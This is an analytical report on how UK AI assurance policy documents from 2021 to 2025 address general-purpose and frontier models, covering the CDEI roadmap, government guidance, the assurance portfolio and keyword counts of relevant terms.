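# How UK AI assurance policy documents treat general-purpose and frontier models

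## What AI assurance means in UK policy, and which bodies write about it

The UK government uses "AI assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy. Since December 2021, government bodies have published documents intended to grow a market for AI assurance. In this market, specialist firms examine AI systems for the companies that build or buy them, much as accountancy firms audit company accounts. The documents are guidance, research and plans, not laws.

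Most of the material in UK AI assurance policy documents concerns AI used in a particular setting, such as a tool that sifts job applications or helps a bank assess mortgages. It therefore takes some searching to find which body the government says should check whether a model could help someone mount a cyber attack. For the most capable models, the government refers readers, in a few sentences, to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that tests such models. To judge what those sentences cover, a reader needs to know some of the vocabulary, and who wrote each document and when.

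### Assurance and the financial audit

The word "assurance" came to AI from accountancy. A company draws up its own accounts, which its investors cannot check themselves, so an outside accounting firm examines the records against accounting rules and gives an opinion that investors can rely on. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the government's hub for work on the responsible use of data and AI, modelled AI assurance on this arrangement in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) and adopted the accountants' five elements of an assurance engagement.

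The three verbs in the definition refer to separate tasks. In the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), measuring means gathering data, numerical or otherwise, on how a system works. Evaluating means assessing the system's risks and impacts, for example against benchmarks in a published standard. Communicating means giving the findings to the people who need them, in a report, a dashboard or, in the longer run, a certificate.

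Suppose a team tests whether a model could help with hacking by recording how often it completes a practice break-in. The team has taken a measurement, but assurance in the government's sense also requires the last two steps, in which somebody decides which score is acceptable and tells the people who will rely on the model. The guidance says this requires agreed standards, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Specialists who test AI models also use the word "evaluation", but they mean only the test, which may not include a judgement on whether the model is acceptable.

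Trust is people's reliance on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. A firm that adopts a coding assistant because the vendor is famous may be relying on a system that doesn't deserve it, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation called misplaced trust. It called the opposite mistake, in which people refuse a good system and lose its benefits, unjustified mistrust. Assurance is supposed to produce justified trust. To do so, it has to find out whether the system is trustworthy (an information problem) and get that finding to people in a form they can use (a communication problem).

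Assurance can also make matters worse. The Centre cited the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed cars to give false emissions figures under test, as a case where a mature system of checks failed. It also warned that an assessor who offers certainty about something inherently uncertain may raise the risk of harm, because everyone else then takes less care. That warning applies directly to tests for rare and severe risks, where people can easily mistake a clean result for a guarantee.

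### First, second and third parties

The value of a check depends partly on who carries it out. First-party assurance comes from the organisation responsible for the system, as when a developer tests its own model. Second-party assurance comes from whoever will rely on the system, such as a bank that examines a product before buying it. Third-party assurance comes from a body independent of both. The Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023) sets a broader test of independence, under which the assessor must be independent of any party with an interest in the outcome.

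The CDEI thought that first- and second-party checks would often be too weak, because the companies involved have a commercial interest in a favourable result. Yet developers do a great deal of the checking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, including 225 AI developers and 84 specialist assurance companies. The department attributed this to developers being able to see how a model was built and how it behaves in testing, while outsiders often cannot get access. The most independent assessors therefore tend to have the least information, and developers have an incentive to restrict access to valuable models.

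### Audit, certification and accreditation

Audit, certification and accreditation mean different things. An audit examines evidence against a set of requirements. A compliance audit, for instance, reviews whether a company follows its own policies, outside regulations and the law. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person has met a standard after testing. Accreditation is a judgement on the certifier, which both the CDEI and the Department for Business and Trade, in its guidance page *Accreditation*, describe as "checking the checkers".

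The government appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the UK's sole national accreditation body under 2009 regulations. The trade department warns that an organisation that falsely suggests it holds this status may be committing an offence. None of these documents describes similar legal protection for the word "assurance", and a consultancy can sell AI assurance without accreditation.

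ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Certification against it is evidence about a developer's procedures, but not direct evidence about whether its model can write malicious software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the most recent of the main documents, reported that UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against this standard. The roadmap also excluded the certification of AI products from its plans. It proposed first building a profession of certified or registered individuals, so a quality mark under that plan would apply to the assessor rather than the model.

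### Models, systems and the words for the most capable AI

A model is the trained component that produces the output, and a system is the product or tool people use, which contains one or more models. The government gives the example of GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, and ChatGPT, a system that used it. A check on ChatGPT also covers whatever OpenAI has built around the model, including any filters on what users may ask. Another company may put the same model into a product with different filters, or none, so a check on ChatGPT would reveal little about that product.

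The UK government defines assurance in terms of the trustworthiness of AI systems, but it also lists training data, models and the wider setting in which people use a system as proper subjects for assurance techniques. The definition therefore does not exclude checks on a model alone, though whether anyone has a duty to perform them is a separate question.

British policy generally focuses on how people use AI. Under the context-based approach, which ministers set out in a March 2023 white paper, existing regulators apply a common set of principles to AI within their own sectors, and the risk depends on the context of use. This suits an AI medical device, which already has a regulator. It fits less easily with a general-purpose model (also called a foundation model), which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. In older documents, the term can mean something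 else. When the CDEI described AI as "general purpose" in 2021, it meant that AI as a whole has uses in many fields, and was not referring to a particular kind of model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can lose this status when newer models overtake it, even if it hasn't changed. A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, including human extinction.

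Official documents rarely use these four terms consistently. In February 2024 the government used "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" without defining either. It referred to dangerous capabilities as "potentially harmful capabilities", and mentioned catastrophic risk only in part of one sentence, on the debate over "existential risks to humanity", before turning to bias, privacy and job losses as more immediate concerns. In November 2024 DSIT referred to "the most powerful AI systems". By September 2025 the wording had expanded to include "highly capable AI", "advanced AI" and "transformative AI".

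Of these terms, only "transformative AI" comes with anything like a definition. The UK government describes it as AI that performs at human level or above across most cognitive tasks. That is a much higher bar than the frontier, since a model could give a hacker serious help long before it could do most cognitive tasks as well as a person. "Transformative AI" in one passage and "advanced AI" in another may therefore not cover the same models.

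### The documents in order

- 8 December 2021: the CDEI publishes *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, with an extended version and a guide for practitioners.
- 7 June 2023: the CDEI launches the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies, with the technology trade association techUK.
- 12 February 2024: the government publishes *Introduction to AI assurance*, guidance for organisations new to the subject.
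- 6 November 2024: DSIT publishes *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a study of the assurance market with a list of government actions.
- 3 September 2025: the government publishes the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, with plans for a profession and an £11 million innovation fund.

These documents differ in official status. The 2021 roadmap appears on the government's website as an independent report, the February 2024 text as guidance and the November 2024 text as research and analysis. The case studies in the portfolio have even less official weight. When the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation announced the collection in *From principles to practice* (2023), it said that including a technique did not mean the government endorsed it.

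The list also spans the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024. The definition of assurance stayed the same, and the Labour ministers who signed the forewords of November 2024 and September 2025 kept their predecessors' terms. The name of the office responsible changed more often.

### The bodies and their changes of name

- 2018: the government sets up the CDEI.
- March 2023: at the end of the financial year the CDEI still belongs to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.
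- 6 February 2024: the CDEI, by now working within DSIT, becomes the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA).
- January 2025: DSIT divides the RTA's work among other teams, and AI assurance goes to the department's new AI Opportunities Unit.

According to the UK government's news story *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), ministers changed the body's name to reflect its mission more accurately. UKAuthority reported that they also dropped the separate brand of the Office for AI, the team that had been preparing the white paper on regulation, at the same time. The February 2024 guidance came out six days later.

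*Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the last post on the blog of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), explained that the unit's work on the public sector would join the Government Digital Service and its work on public attitudes would join a digital inclusion team. Eight days later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) page for the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2025) still described the RTA as a directorate within the department. In October 2025, Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, said in a written answer that the unit had ceased to exist as a distinct directorate and that other policy teams had taken over its functions. Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces the answer under the title *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*.

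The CDEI, the RTA and the AI Opportunities Unit are successive homes of the same line of work. AISI is a separate body with its own remit. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, so the two 2024 documents use that name and the 2025 roadmap uses the new one. The two lines of work meet in the consortium that the government promised in September 2025 to prepare for an assurance profession. There, AISI shares the innovation and measurement work with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards.

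## How to check whether a document covers frontier models

Official terms for the most capable models keep changing, so searching for one phrase can't settle whether a document covers a given model. For example, the 2025 roadmap doesn't contain the word "frontier", but in it the government announces an innovation fund for work on the risks of highly capable AI. Asking four questions about one passage at a time gives a more reliable answer.

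1. The model question: does the passage name general-purpose or frontier models?
2. The risk question: does it name a dangerous capability or a catastrophic risk?
3. The method question: does it give a technique, standard or threshold that somebody could use on that model and that risk?
4. The body question: does it make a body responsible for the work, or pay one, and is that body AISI?

### Answering the questions

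The question about models is the easiest for a document to pass. For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A passage on frontier AI is therefore also about general-purpose models, but one on general-purpose models may be about old and weak ones. A document also passes if it names a product, as the UK government's 2024 guidance does with GPT-4.

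Officials mostly write about "AI systems" in general, and a product built on a frontier model is an AI system, so on a generous reading every document covers frontier models. That reading is correct for ordinary harms. An employer who sifts job applications with a frontier model can use the advice on bias audits as readily as one who uses a simple scoring tool. It makes sense to record these documents as "yes, by implication" and use the other questions to tell them apart.

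The answer to the risk question is "yes" only if the document names a particular harm, such as help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. The words "safety" and "harm" are too vague, because officials usually used them to mean biased decisions, lost privacy or a faulty product. In 2021, for example, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described a framework for auditing "AI Safety" from the non-profit ForHumanity. The framework's categories were bias, privacy, ethics, trust and cybersecurity. In February 2024 the government wrote of "potentially harmful capabilities", which is closer because it refers to what a model can do. The government named no particular capability, so a fair answer is "in part".

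The method question takes the most work to answer. A diagram on bias audits in the UK government's 2024 guidance offers a pattern. It pairs published standards with what an auditor has to settle: what "bias" means, which metrics to use, what result is acceptable, and what processes the organisation has in place. A reader can replace "bias" with "help with hacking" and check whether a passage answers any of these. The government worked through only the bias case, and listed standards for it such as ISO/IEC TR 24027.

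The body question is whether a document gives a duty or money to any body. In November 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised extra money for AISI's Systemic Safety Grant programme, without giving a sum, so the answer is yes and the body is AISI. The answer is also yes for the fund that the UK government announced in 2025, but that money goes to successful applicants. A passage that names AISI as the body dealing with a model or risk is a handover, and a reader who still needs a method has to look for one in AISI's own publications.

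### Why a mention is not coverage

A passage can name a frontier model and a catastrophic risk without giving a firm anything to carry out. The accounting model adopted in 2021 helps explain what is missing. Its five elements are three parties, subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, subject matter is appropriate only if an assessor can identify it and evaluate it consistently against the criteria. Naming a frontier model and a risk identifies the subject matter, but it doesn't supply the criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging it, or show how much evidence would be enough. Two competent assessors could therefore run different tests and reach opposite conclusions while both following the document.

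These documents do fully cover some other risks. In one example from the UK government's 2024 guidance, a company worries that its system for sifting job candidates may be unfairly biased. An outside auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the systems, and tests the outcomes. The auditor finds that the model favours candidates from a certain area, which may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, and helps the developers correct it. The example identifies the system, the harm, the method and the responsible party. The same guidance only mentions existential risk, in half a sentence that gives no method.

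The method question accepts a technique, a standard or a threshold, and doesn't require all three, because standards for AI are immature in general. The UK government wrote in 2025 that it was unclear what standards AI systems and their assessors should meet, and even the bias diagram leaves open whether some bias is acceptable. A passage that gives a way to measure something but no threshold gets a qualified yes, because it supports an evaluation in the narrow sense but leaves someone else to judge the result. In 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation expected agreement on measurement to come first and thresholds for acceptable performance to follow.

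A document that describes a method but names no model is harder to judge. The definition of a risk assessment in the government's 2024 guidance includes the use of a technology for misinformation "or other malicious purposes". A developer could take that as a reason to consider hacking or weapons. But the guidance illustrates the technique with a workshop and a questionnaire, which won't show whether a model can write working attack code. The definition therefore supports a weak yes on the method question at most.

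### Counting the words

The table below shows how often nine terms appear in the main documents. For 2021, it covers both the short and extended versions of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's roadmap. The counts ignore capitalisation, treat "general purpose" and "general-purpose" as the same term, and include footnotes but not web addresses. Where some hits are false, the figure in brackets excludes them.

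| Term | 2021 roadmap, short | 2021 roadmap, extended | February 2024 guidance | November 2024 report | 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| general-purpose | 0 | 2 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| foundation model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| large language model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| frontier | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 3 | 1 (0) | 0 |
| advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| transformative | 2 (0) | 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 4 (3) |
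| existential | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Safety/Security Institute | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| All nine terms | 3 (0) | 3 (0) | 10 (9) | 9 (7) | 8 (7) |

The figures for the short 2021 roadmap and the February 2024 guidance come from the PDFs, and the rest come from the web versions, which can omit material. The extended roadmap's page shows only the words "Table with three columns" in place of six tables. The short PDF has a three-column summary on the same six themes that contains none of the nine terms, so the missing tables probably don't affect the counts. The web version of the November 2024 report has only a description of an infographic about the government's planned actions, so a zero in that column is worth checking against the PDF version. The counts exclude the report's three annexes, which are separate documents.

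The three later documents have similar totals, but the totals are made up of different terms. Six of the nine hits in the November 2024 report are the institute's name, so the report often mentions the institute but hardly mentions models. In the February 2024 guidance, all three uses of "frontier" are in one box on page 13 of 44. The count for "frontier" then drops to zero because the government's vocabulary changed, and a reader who tracked only that word would wrongly conclude that the government had lost interest. The zeros for the institute in 2021 mean even less, since it did not yet exist.

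### False hits

Neither use of "general-purpose" in the extended 2021 roadmap refers to a general-purpose AI model. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation called AI a "general purpose group of technologies" to explain why assessors need to know the field in which people use a system. It also described a general-purpose reasoning engine from the company Imandra, an assurance tool that checks mathematically how an algorithm will behave.

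Every match for "frontier" in the 2021 and November 2024 documents refers to the consultancy Frontier Economics. According to the firm's report *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, DSIT commissioned it to assess the size of the market and its barriers. The Centre cited the firm's research for the Open Data Institute, on trust and on the market for data assurance, in 2021.

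The meaning of "transformative" changes partway through the series. The short 2021 roadmap and both 2024 documents contain almost the same sentence, that AI "offers transformative opportunities", in praise of its economic benefits. Two of the four uses in 2025 are in the phrase "transformative AI", which refers to a level of capability. The third concerns new capabilities that will need new tests, and the fourth is a minister's rhetoric in the foreword. Searching for "foundation" is similarly unreliable because it also finds "foundational" standards, which define terms and have no connection with foundation models.

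### Passages a search misses

A search for the nine terms misses some of the most relevant passages, including the clause on malicious purposes. The 2024 guidance places GPT-4 within the scope of assurance techniques without calling it a large language model or using any other term on the list. In the November 2024 report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described planned legal requirements for companies developing "the most powerful AI systems", and elsewhere discussed outside researchers' access to data that would help them understand the "capabilities and controllability" of models. The 2025 fund is described as addressing the risks of "high-capability AI systems" in one place and "highly capable AI systems" in another.

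A second search for "capab", "powerful", "malicious" and "GPT" catches all of these. It also returns many irrelevant results, because officials use "capability" for the skills of staff and regulators as well as for what a model can do. In the 2021 documents, it finds nothing about models.

Keyword searches can miss other relevant passages. A search for "AI Security Institute" finds nothing in either 2024 document because the institute was renamed later. In the foreword to the February 2024 guidance, the minister Viscount Camrose referred to the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety without naming it, so searching for either name misses the reference. In the same PDF, "Large Language Models" runs over a line break, so some search tools will miss it.

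### Errors that remain after a careful search

Yes answers to the four questions only count together if they come from one passage, or from passages that refer to each other. The February 2024 guidance mentions existential risk on page 6, AISI on page 13, GPT-4 on page 29 and performance testing on page 31. Together these give some sort of yes to each question, but no passage connects the performance testing to GPT-4's dangerous capabilities or to human extinction.

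Summaries can also mislead. On the web page introducing the 2025 roadmap, the UK government says the innovation fund focuses on the eight sectors of its industrial strategy, but leaves out the wording about high-capability systems. Someone who read only that page would answer no to the risk question, while someone who read only the roadmap would miss the focus on sectors.

A document can mention a technique without including instructions for using it. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is an obvious way to test for dangerous capabilities. The term appears in the November 2024 report as an item in a survey, where 35% of industry respondents were familiar with it, compared with 98% for risk assessments.

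Plans should be read with the same care. In the November 2024 report, the department wrote that the government "intends to introduce binding requirements" on a handful of companies. Because this is only an intention, it counts as a no on the body question until a law or a budget follows.

Finally, a document that doesn't mention frontier models hasn't necessarily excluded them. The 2025 roadmap expressly excludes product certification, so a reader can be sure that it offers no certificate for a frontier model. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not expressly exclude frontier models in 2021. A zero in its columns shows that the subject did not come up, but not whether anyone decided to leave it out.

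## The 2021 roadmap to an AI assurance ecosystem

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) wrote its 2021 roadmap to help the UK build, within five years, a market in which established professional firms and start-ups independently check whether AI systems do what their makers claim. The CDEI's model was the UK cyber security industry, which in 2019 employed 43,000 full-time workers and added nearly £4 billion to the economy. In his foreword, Chris Philp, the minister for technology and the digital economy, presented assurance as a market-based way of managing AI risks that would complement regulation.

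The short version is a brief for decision makers. The extended version gives the reasoning and is the only one in which the CDEI lists the five elements of assurance and discusses what assurance can't do.

To prepare the roadmap, the CDEI reviewed the literature, compared other industries, held workshops and interviews, and ran pilot projects with companies. It also drew on its own work with public bodies in recruitment, policing and defence. In those settings an organisation usually uses an AI system for a particular task, as in most of the roadmap's examples.

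### Six priority areas

The CDEI thought that the UK had the right ingredients for an assurance market but that efforts were fragmented. It named six areas that needed work:

1. **Demand.** Companies that build or buy AI should ask for reliable evidence about its risks. Early demand came mainly from firms worried about their reputation, which created a danger of "ethics washing", where a firm pays for checks that make it look good.
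2. **The market.** Outside firms should supply the skills and independence that developers and buyers lack.
3. **Standards.** Standards bodies should start with how organisations manage AI and how assessors measure risks such as bias.
4. **A profession.** Accreditation and professional bodies should try out ways of recognising competent assessors.
5. **Regulation.** Regulators should turn their concerns into requirements that an assessor can check.
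6. **Independent research.** Companies should let outside researchers examine their systems, as many do in cyber security, where some pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws.

The plan depends on customers who want evidence. The CDEI expected customers in most industries to buy assurance mainly to be confident that a system works as its owner intends. It also listed a duty to address risks to wider society, which it expected to matter more in safety-critical industries.

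### The five elements of assurance

The CDEI took its model of an assurance engagement from accountancy because it thought that profession had set out the requirements most clearly. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that looks for tumours on scans. The five elements would apply as follows:

- **Three parties.** The developer is the responsible party, the assessor is the practitioner, and the hospital is the assurance user.
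- **Subject matter.** The assessor examines something identifiable and measurable, such as how accurately the software finds tumours.
- **Criteria.** The benchmarks here might include the share of tumours that the software may miss.
- **Evidence.** There must be enough of it, and it must be relevant and reliable. Ten thousand scans may be plenty, but they are poor evidence if they come from patients unlike the hospital's own.
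- **Conclusion.** The assessor tells the hospital how much assurance the evidence supports.

Industries apply this structure differently. Some test performance directly, while others review procedures or check that accountable people considered the right issues at the right time. A reader can also compare the five elements with the tests AISI now runs on frontier models.

The CDEI wrote that where a judgement is subjective or open to dispute, the assurance user has to set the criteria or at least agree to them, rather than leave them to the assessor and developer.

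### The range of techniques

The extended roadmap contains nine techniques, each with an example.

| Technique | What the assessor does | Example in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on matters such as equality, human rights or the environment | A Canadian government questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation |
| Impact evaluation | Examines those effects after the system is in use | Council of Europe work on AI and human rights |
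| Risk assessment | Looks for risks to the business, such as damage to its reputation | A platform from the company Holistic AI |
| Bias audit | Checks data and decisions for unfair bias | Etiq AI's software, used in insurance and lending |
| Compliance audit | Compares conduct with internal policies and the law | ForHumanity's audit framework |
| Certification | Attests that a product, organisation or person meets a standard | A scheme from the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute |
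| Conformity assessment | Tests, inspects or certifies a product before it goes on the market | The medicines regulator's work on AI in medical devices |
| Performance testing | Measures a system against benchmarks set in advance | Fiddler's monitoring platform |
| Formal verification | Uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a requirement | Imandra's reasoning engine |

The CDEI arranged eight of the nine assurance techniques, all except risk assessment, on a line from "more ambiguous, unknown" to "more explicit, certain". Impact assessment is at the uncertain end because it deals with future harms that nobody can yet observe. Formal verification, at the other end, works only where an assessor can measure the subject objectively, so it can't guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. According to UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, the CDEI and techUK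 used much the same range in their 2023 portfolio.

A test for dangerous capabilities doesn't have an obvious place on this line. An impact assessment could identify that a model might help with a cyber attack, but not how much it would help. Performance testing could measure that, but only against a requirement. The CDEI warned that such testing can't reveal whether the requirements are flawed, and that most software accidents stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. If no requirement says that a model must not help to make a nerve agent, the model can pass every test and still be able to do so.

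The CDEI defined risk assessment as a search for risks that could disrupt the business carrying it out, so an attack on people outside the company counts only insofar as it disrupts that business. The nine techniques do not include red teaming.

### The four questions applied to the roadmap

The 2021 roadmap covers general-purpose and frontier models by implication at most, since neither the extended version nor the PDF of the short version names one.

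The roadmap does not name dangerous capabilities as a risk. In the short version, the CDEI listed what companies should ask about a system: whether it is robust, complies with regulation, and is accurate and free from unacceptable bias, what its privacy and security risks are, and how the organisation manages them. "Security risks" comes closest to a dangerous capability, but the CDEI didn't specify what kind of attack it meant or who might be harmed.

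The roadmap also gives no method for assessing dangerous capabilities. A developer could adapt some of its nine techniques, but the CDEI did not apply any of them to a dangerous capability or give a relevant standard or threshold. It also does not make any body responsible for assessing these capabilities. The CDEI took on several tasks itself, including a guide for practitioners, a forum on accreditation and support for a new AI Standards Hub, but none of them concerned what models might enable people to do.

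The CDEI's examples include racial and gender bias in commercial AI services, medical devices, recruitment tools, self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships. The CDEI also compared a medical device with a chatbot that recommends content in a media app, and said the device would need far stricter assurance. That advice is sensible for two products with fixed uses, but it is less helpful when the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, which may be able to do much more than recommend films. A user who gets past the app's restrictions could reach those other abilities through a product classed as low-risk.

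### Why a general-purpose model fits the five elements badly

The hospital's software has one task, which determines who will rely on it, what to measure, which errors matter and which scans make a fair test. A general-purpose model has no single task when its developer releases it. It can be sold to a hospital, a bank and a games studio, and to members of the public who will use it in ways that nobody listed.

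This leaves the assessor without an agreed subject matter. An assessor judging whether the model is trustworthy could examine its medical answers, its computer code or how it responds to children, and a good result on one would be little evidence about the others. Criteria are just as hard to settle because the CDEI tied them to context. It noted that medicine requires far greater accuracy than other settings, and thought universal standards could be harmful where risks differ between sectors. Until someone chooses a sector, the assessor has no context on which to base a benchmark.

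The three-party arrangement causes a separate problem, which may be the more serious one for catastrophic risk. A firm that buys a coding assistant cares whether the code runs, but it has little reason to pay someone to find out whether the underlying model could help a stranger design a pathogen, since most of the victims would be other people. The CDEI included "affected individuals" among those who need assurance, but it meant citizens, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions or facial recognition and need enough information to exercise their rights.

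*The need for effective AI assurance*, a CDEI blog post from April 2021, says that regulators, developers and users need to check that AI tools are "functioning as expected". The extended roadmap uses the same phrase. A model that gives correct instructions for breaking into a network may be functioning as expected, so a check designed to find malfunctions could miss the danger, which comes from the model's competence.

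Part of the difficulty goes away if an assessor asks a narrower question, such as whether a named version of a model can complete a given set of practice break-ins without human help. This subject matter is identifiable, and two assessors could measure it in the same way. A common threshold might be easier to agree on than one for bias, because hardly any customers outside security testing want software that helps attackers. The five elements therefore don't rule out assurance of dangerous capabilities, but somebody would still have to write the criteria, and somebody other than an ordinary customer would probably have to ask for the work.

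### The limits that the CDEI acknowledged

The passages most relevant to frontier models are about the limits of assurance. The CDEI distinguished checks on whether a system works and complies with rules from checks on "more open ended risks", such as whether an individual decision is fair, where rules aren't enough and somebody has to use judgement. For the effects of AI on society, it thought people would always have to judge which harms to consider, how much harm is acceptable and who must reduce it. The same applies to a model that might help with a weapon. The CDEI allowed assessors to use judgement but didn't explain how to use it well.

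The CDEI warned against offering certainty about uncertain matters, for example by certifying something when there is no standard. Doing so either gives people unjustified confidence or convinces nobody. The CDEI also warned against the reverse error of spending a lot of effort on open-ended assessment when an accepted standard would allow a simple test. The first warning implies that when a dangerous-capability test finds nothing, the assessor should report only that particular testers, with a given amount of time and particular methods, did not find the ability.

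Alongside the Volkswagen scandal, the CDEI cited the 2008 financial crisis as a failure of a mature system of checks. Credit rating agencies had given mortgage securities their highest rating while ignoring correlated risk, the chance that many loans would go bad together. Something similar could happen when many companies build products on the same general-purpose model, since each product may pass its own check yet one flaw in the model could affect them all. The CDEI did not draw this parallel, which would have required it to look beyond individual products.

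The CDEI also anticipated that assessors would have difficulty getting access to models. Developers might refuse outside audits for fear of losing trade secrets, so assessors would need enough access to reach a judgement while protecting the developer's intellectual property. The CDEI did not propose a way to achieve this, and the government was still treating access as a policy problem in 2025.

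Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, thought that companies would open their systems only if the law required it or if a stronger culture of transparency developed. They also doubted the comparison with accountancy and cyber security, because those are mature industries with established rules and AI assurance covers a broader field. They argued that standards take so long to write that newer technology may overtake them. All six authors were affiliated with Holistic AI, the firm that the CDEI had used as its example of risk assessment, so they had a commercial interest in how the market developed. One of their complaints was that assurance firms in effect carry the risk if a system fails. Their point about speed is still a good one, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after their article appeared. The point did not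 depend on an interest in catastrophic risk.

### What the government had already said about general AI

General-purpose models were already known when the CDEI wrote the roadmap. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020, a large language model that could attempt many kinds of writing task from a short instruction. Researchers at Stanford University published a paper on the opportunities and risks of "foundation models" in August 2021, four months before the roadmap. The CDEI mentioned neither. Its example of a scientific breakthrough was AlphaFold, a system from the London company DeepMind that does only one task, predicting the shapes of proteins.

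The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, had discussed much more general systems. It said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities that doesn't act as people intend. The strategy still focused first on the economic and social effects of existing systems, but it also named present dangers, including deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. It said the government would need to keep a broad view of threats as AI became more general.

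The strategy includes sections on both assurance and long-term risk, two pages apart, but ministers did not connect them. They also gave the work to different people:

- The CDEI was to publish its assurance roadmap within three months.
- The Office for AI, the team then responsible for AI policy across government, was to coordinate work on assessing long-term AI safety and risks.
- The government was to work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The timetable for this was twelve months and beyond.

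So the government had separated assurance from catastrophic risk about two years before AISI existed. The last of the three commitments was also modest, since the government promised only to understand the problem.

The CDEI cited the strategy's ambition to have the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system of AI governance and its plan to pilot the AI Standards Hub, but did not discuss its section on risk. Although ministers had listed misinformation as a threat, the CDEI mentioned it only as a problem that AI could help to tackle. The division of work or the government's preference for dealing with existing systems first may explain the omission, but the CDEI gave no reason in either version of the roadmap.

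The roadmap also did not name anyone developers could ask about catastrophic risk. The CDEI referred to the Office for AI several times as its partner on standards and on the planned white paper, but never in connection with safety.

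## The portfolio of assurance techniques

The 2021 roadmap had one short example for each assurance technique. In June 2023, the CDEI opened the Portfolio of AI assurance techniques, a searchable collection of longer case studies on GOV.UK in which organisations describe how they check AI systems. The CDEI started it because companies had told its researchers that even if they wanted to check their systems, they often didn't know which techniques existed or how to apply them.

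Testing firms also describe their own work on language models in the portfolio, so it is a sensible place to look for tests for dangerous capabilities. Several entries are known to concern large language models, but none of these describes such a test.

### Who writes the entries and who checks them

Organisations write their own entries. Before the launch, they submitted them through techUK's online form, *AI Assurance case studies*, which had fields for the sector, the type of technique and a description of up to 200 words. Questions about benefits and limitations were optional, and none covered what the check had found. The CDEI was to "sift and quality assure" the answers for their relevance to AI assurance, trustworthiness and the government's proposed principles for regulating AI, which a reviewer can do without knowing whether a technique works. Since the launch, organisations in any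 sector have been able to submit entries by email.

The published entries have a similar outline. The provider describes the technique, relates it to the five principles in the 2023 white paper on regulation, explains why it took this approach, and lists benefits and limitations. The outline has no heading for results. Some providers report a few, but most of the language-model entries contain none.

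The CDEI made clear at the launch that inclusion in the portfolio is not a government endorsement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which copies portfolio entries into its international *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, could give a different impression, because it called them "vetted use cases" when it announced the arrangement. Yet according to the catalogue's disclaimer, neither the OECD nor its member countries, which include the UK, have vetted or endorsed the tools. The disclaimer is the safer guide, since the only vetting the CDEI described was for relevance.

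### How the portfolio sorts them

The search page, *AI assurance techniques*, has six filters. The last column of this table gives the closest fit for a hypothetical entry on whether a general-purpose model can help with hacking.

| Filter | Number of options | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | 9 | Natural language processing and generation |
| Sector | 18 | Digital and communications, or all 18 |
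| Regulatory principle | 5 | Safety, security and robustness |
| Business function | 10 | Risk management |
| Technique | 11 | Performance testing |
| Approach (technical, procedural or educational) | 3 | Technical |

Nothing in the published rules therefore stops a provider from filing such an entry. The sector filter fits worst because its options come from standard industry codes, which suit a tool for banks or farms better than a general-purpose model.

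The 11 techniques are the nine from the 2021 roadmap plus data assurance and "assurance warranty". The list still omits red teaming and has no category for testing what a model can do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defines eight of the techniques in its guide to the portfolio and indicates when to use them. It recommends performance testing from the modelling and design stage until the system is in live use, so a developer could apply it before release. But the guide's definition of performance testing depends on requirements set in advance.

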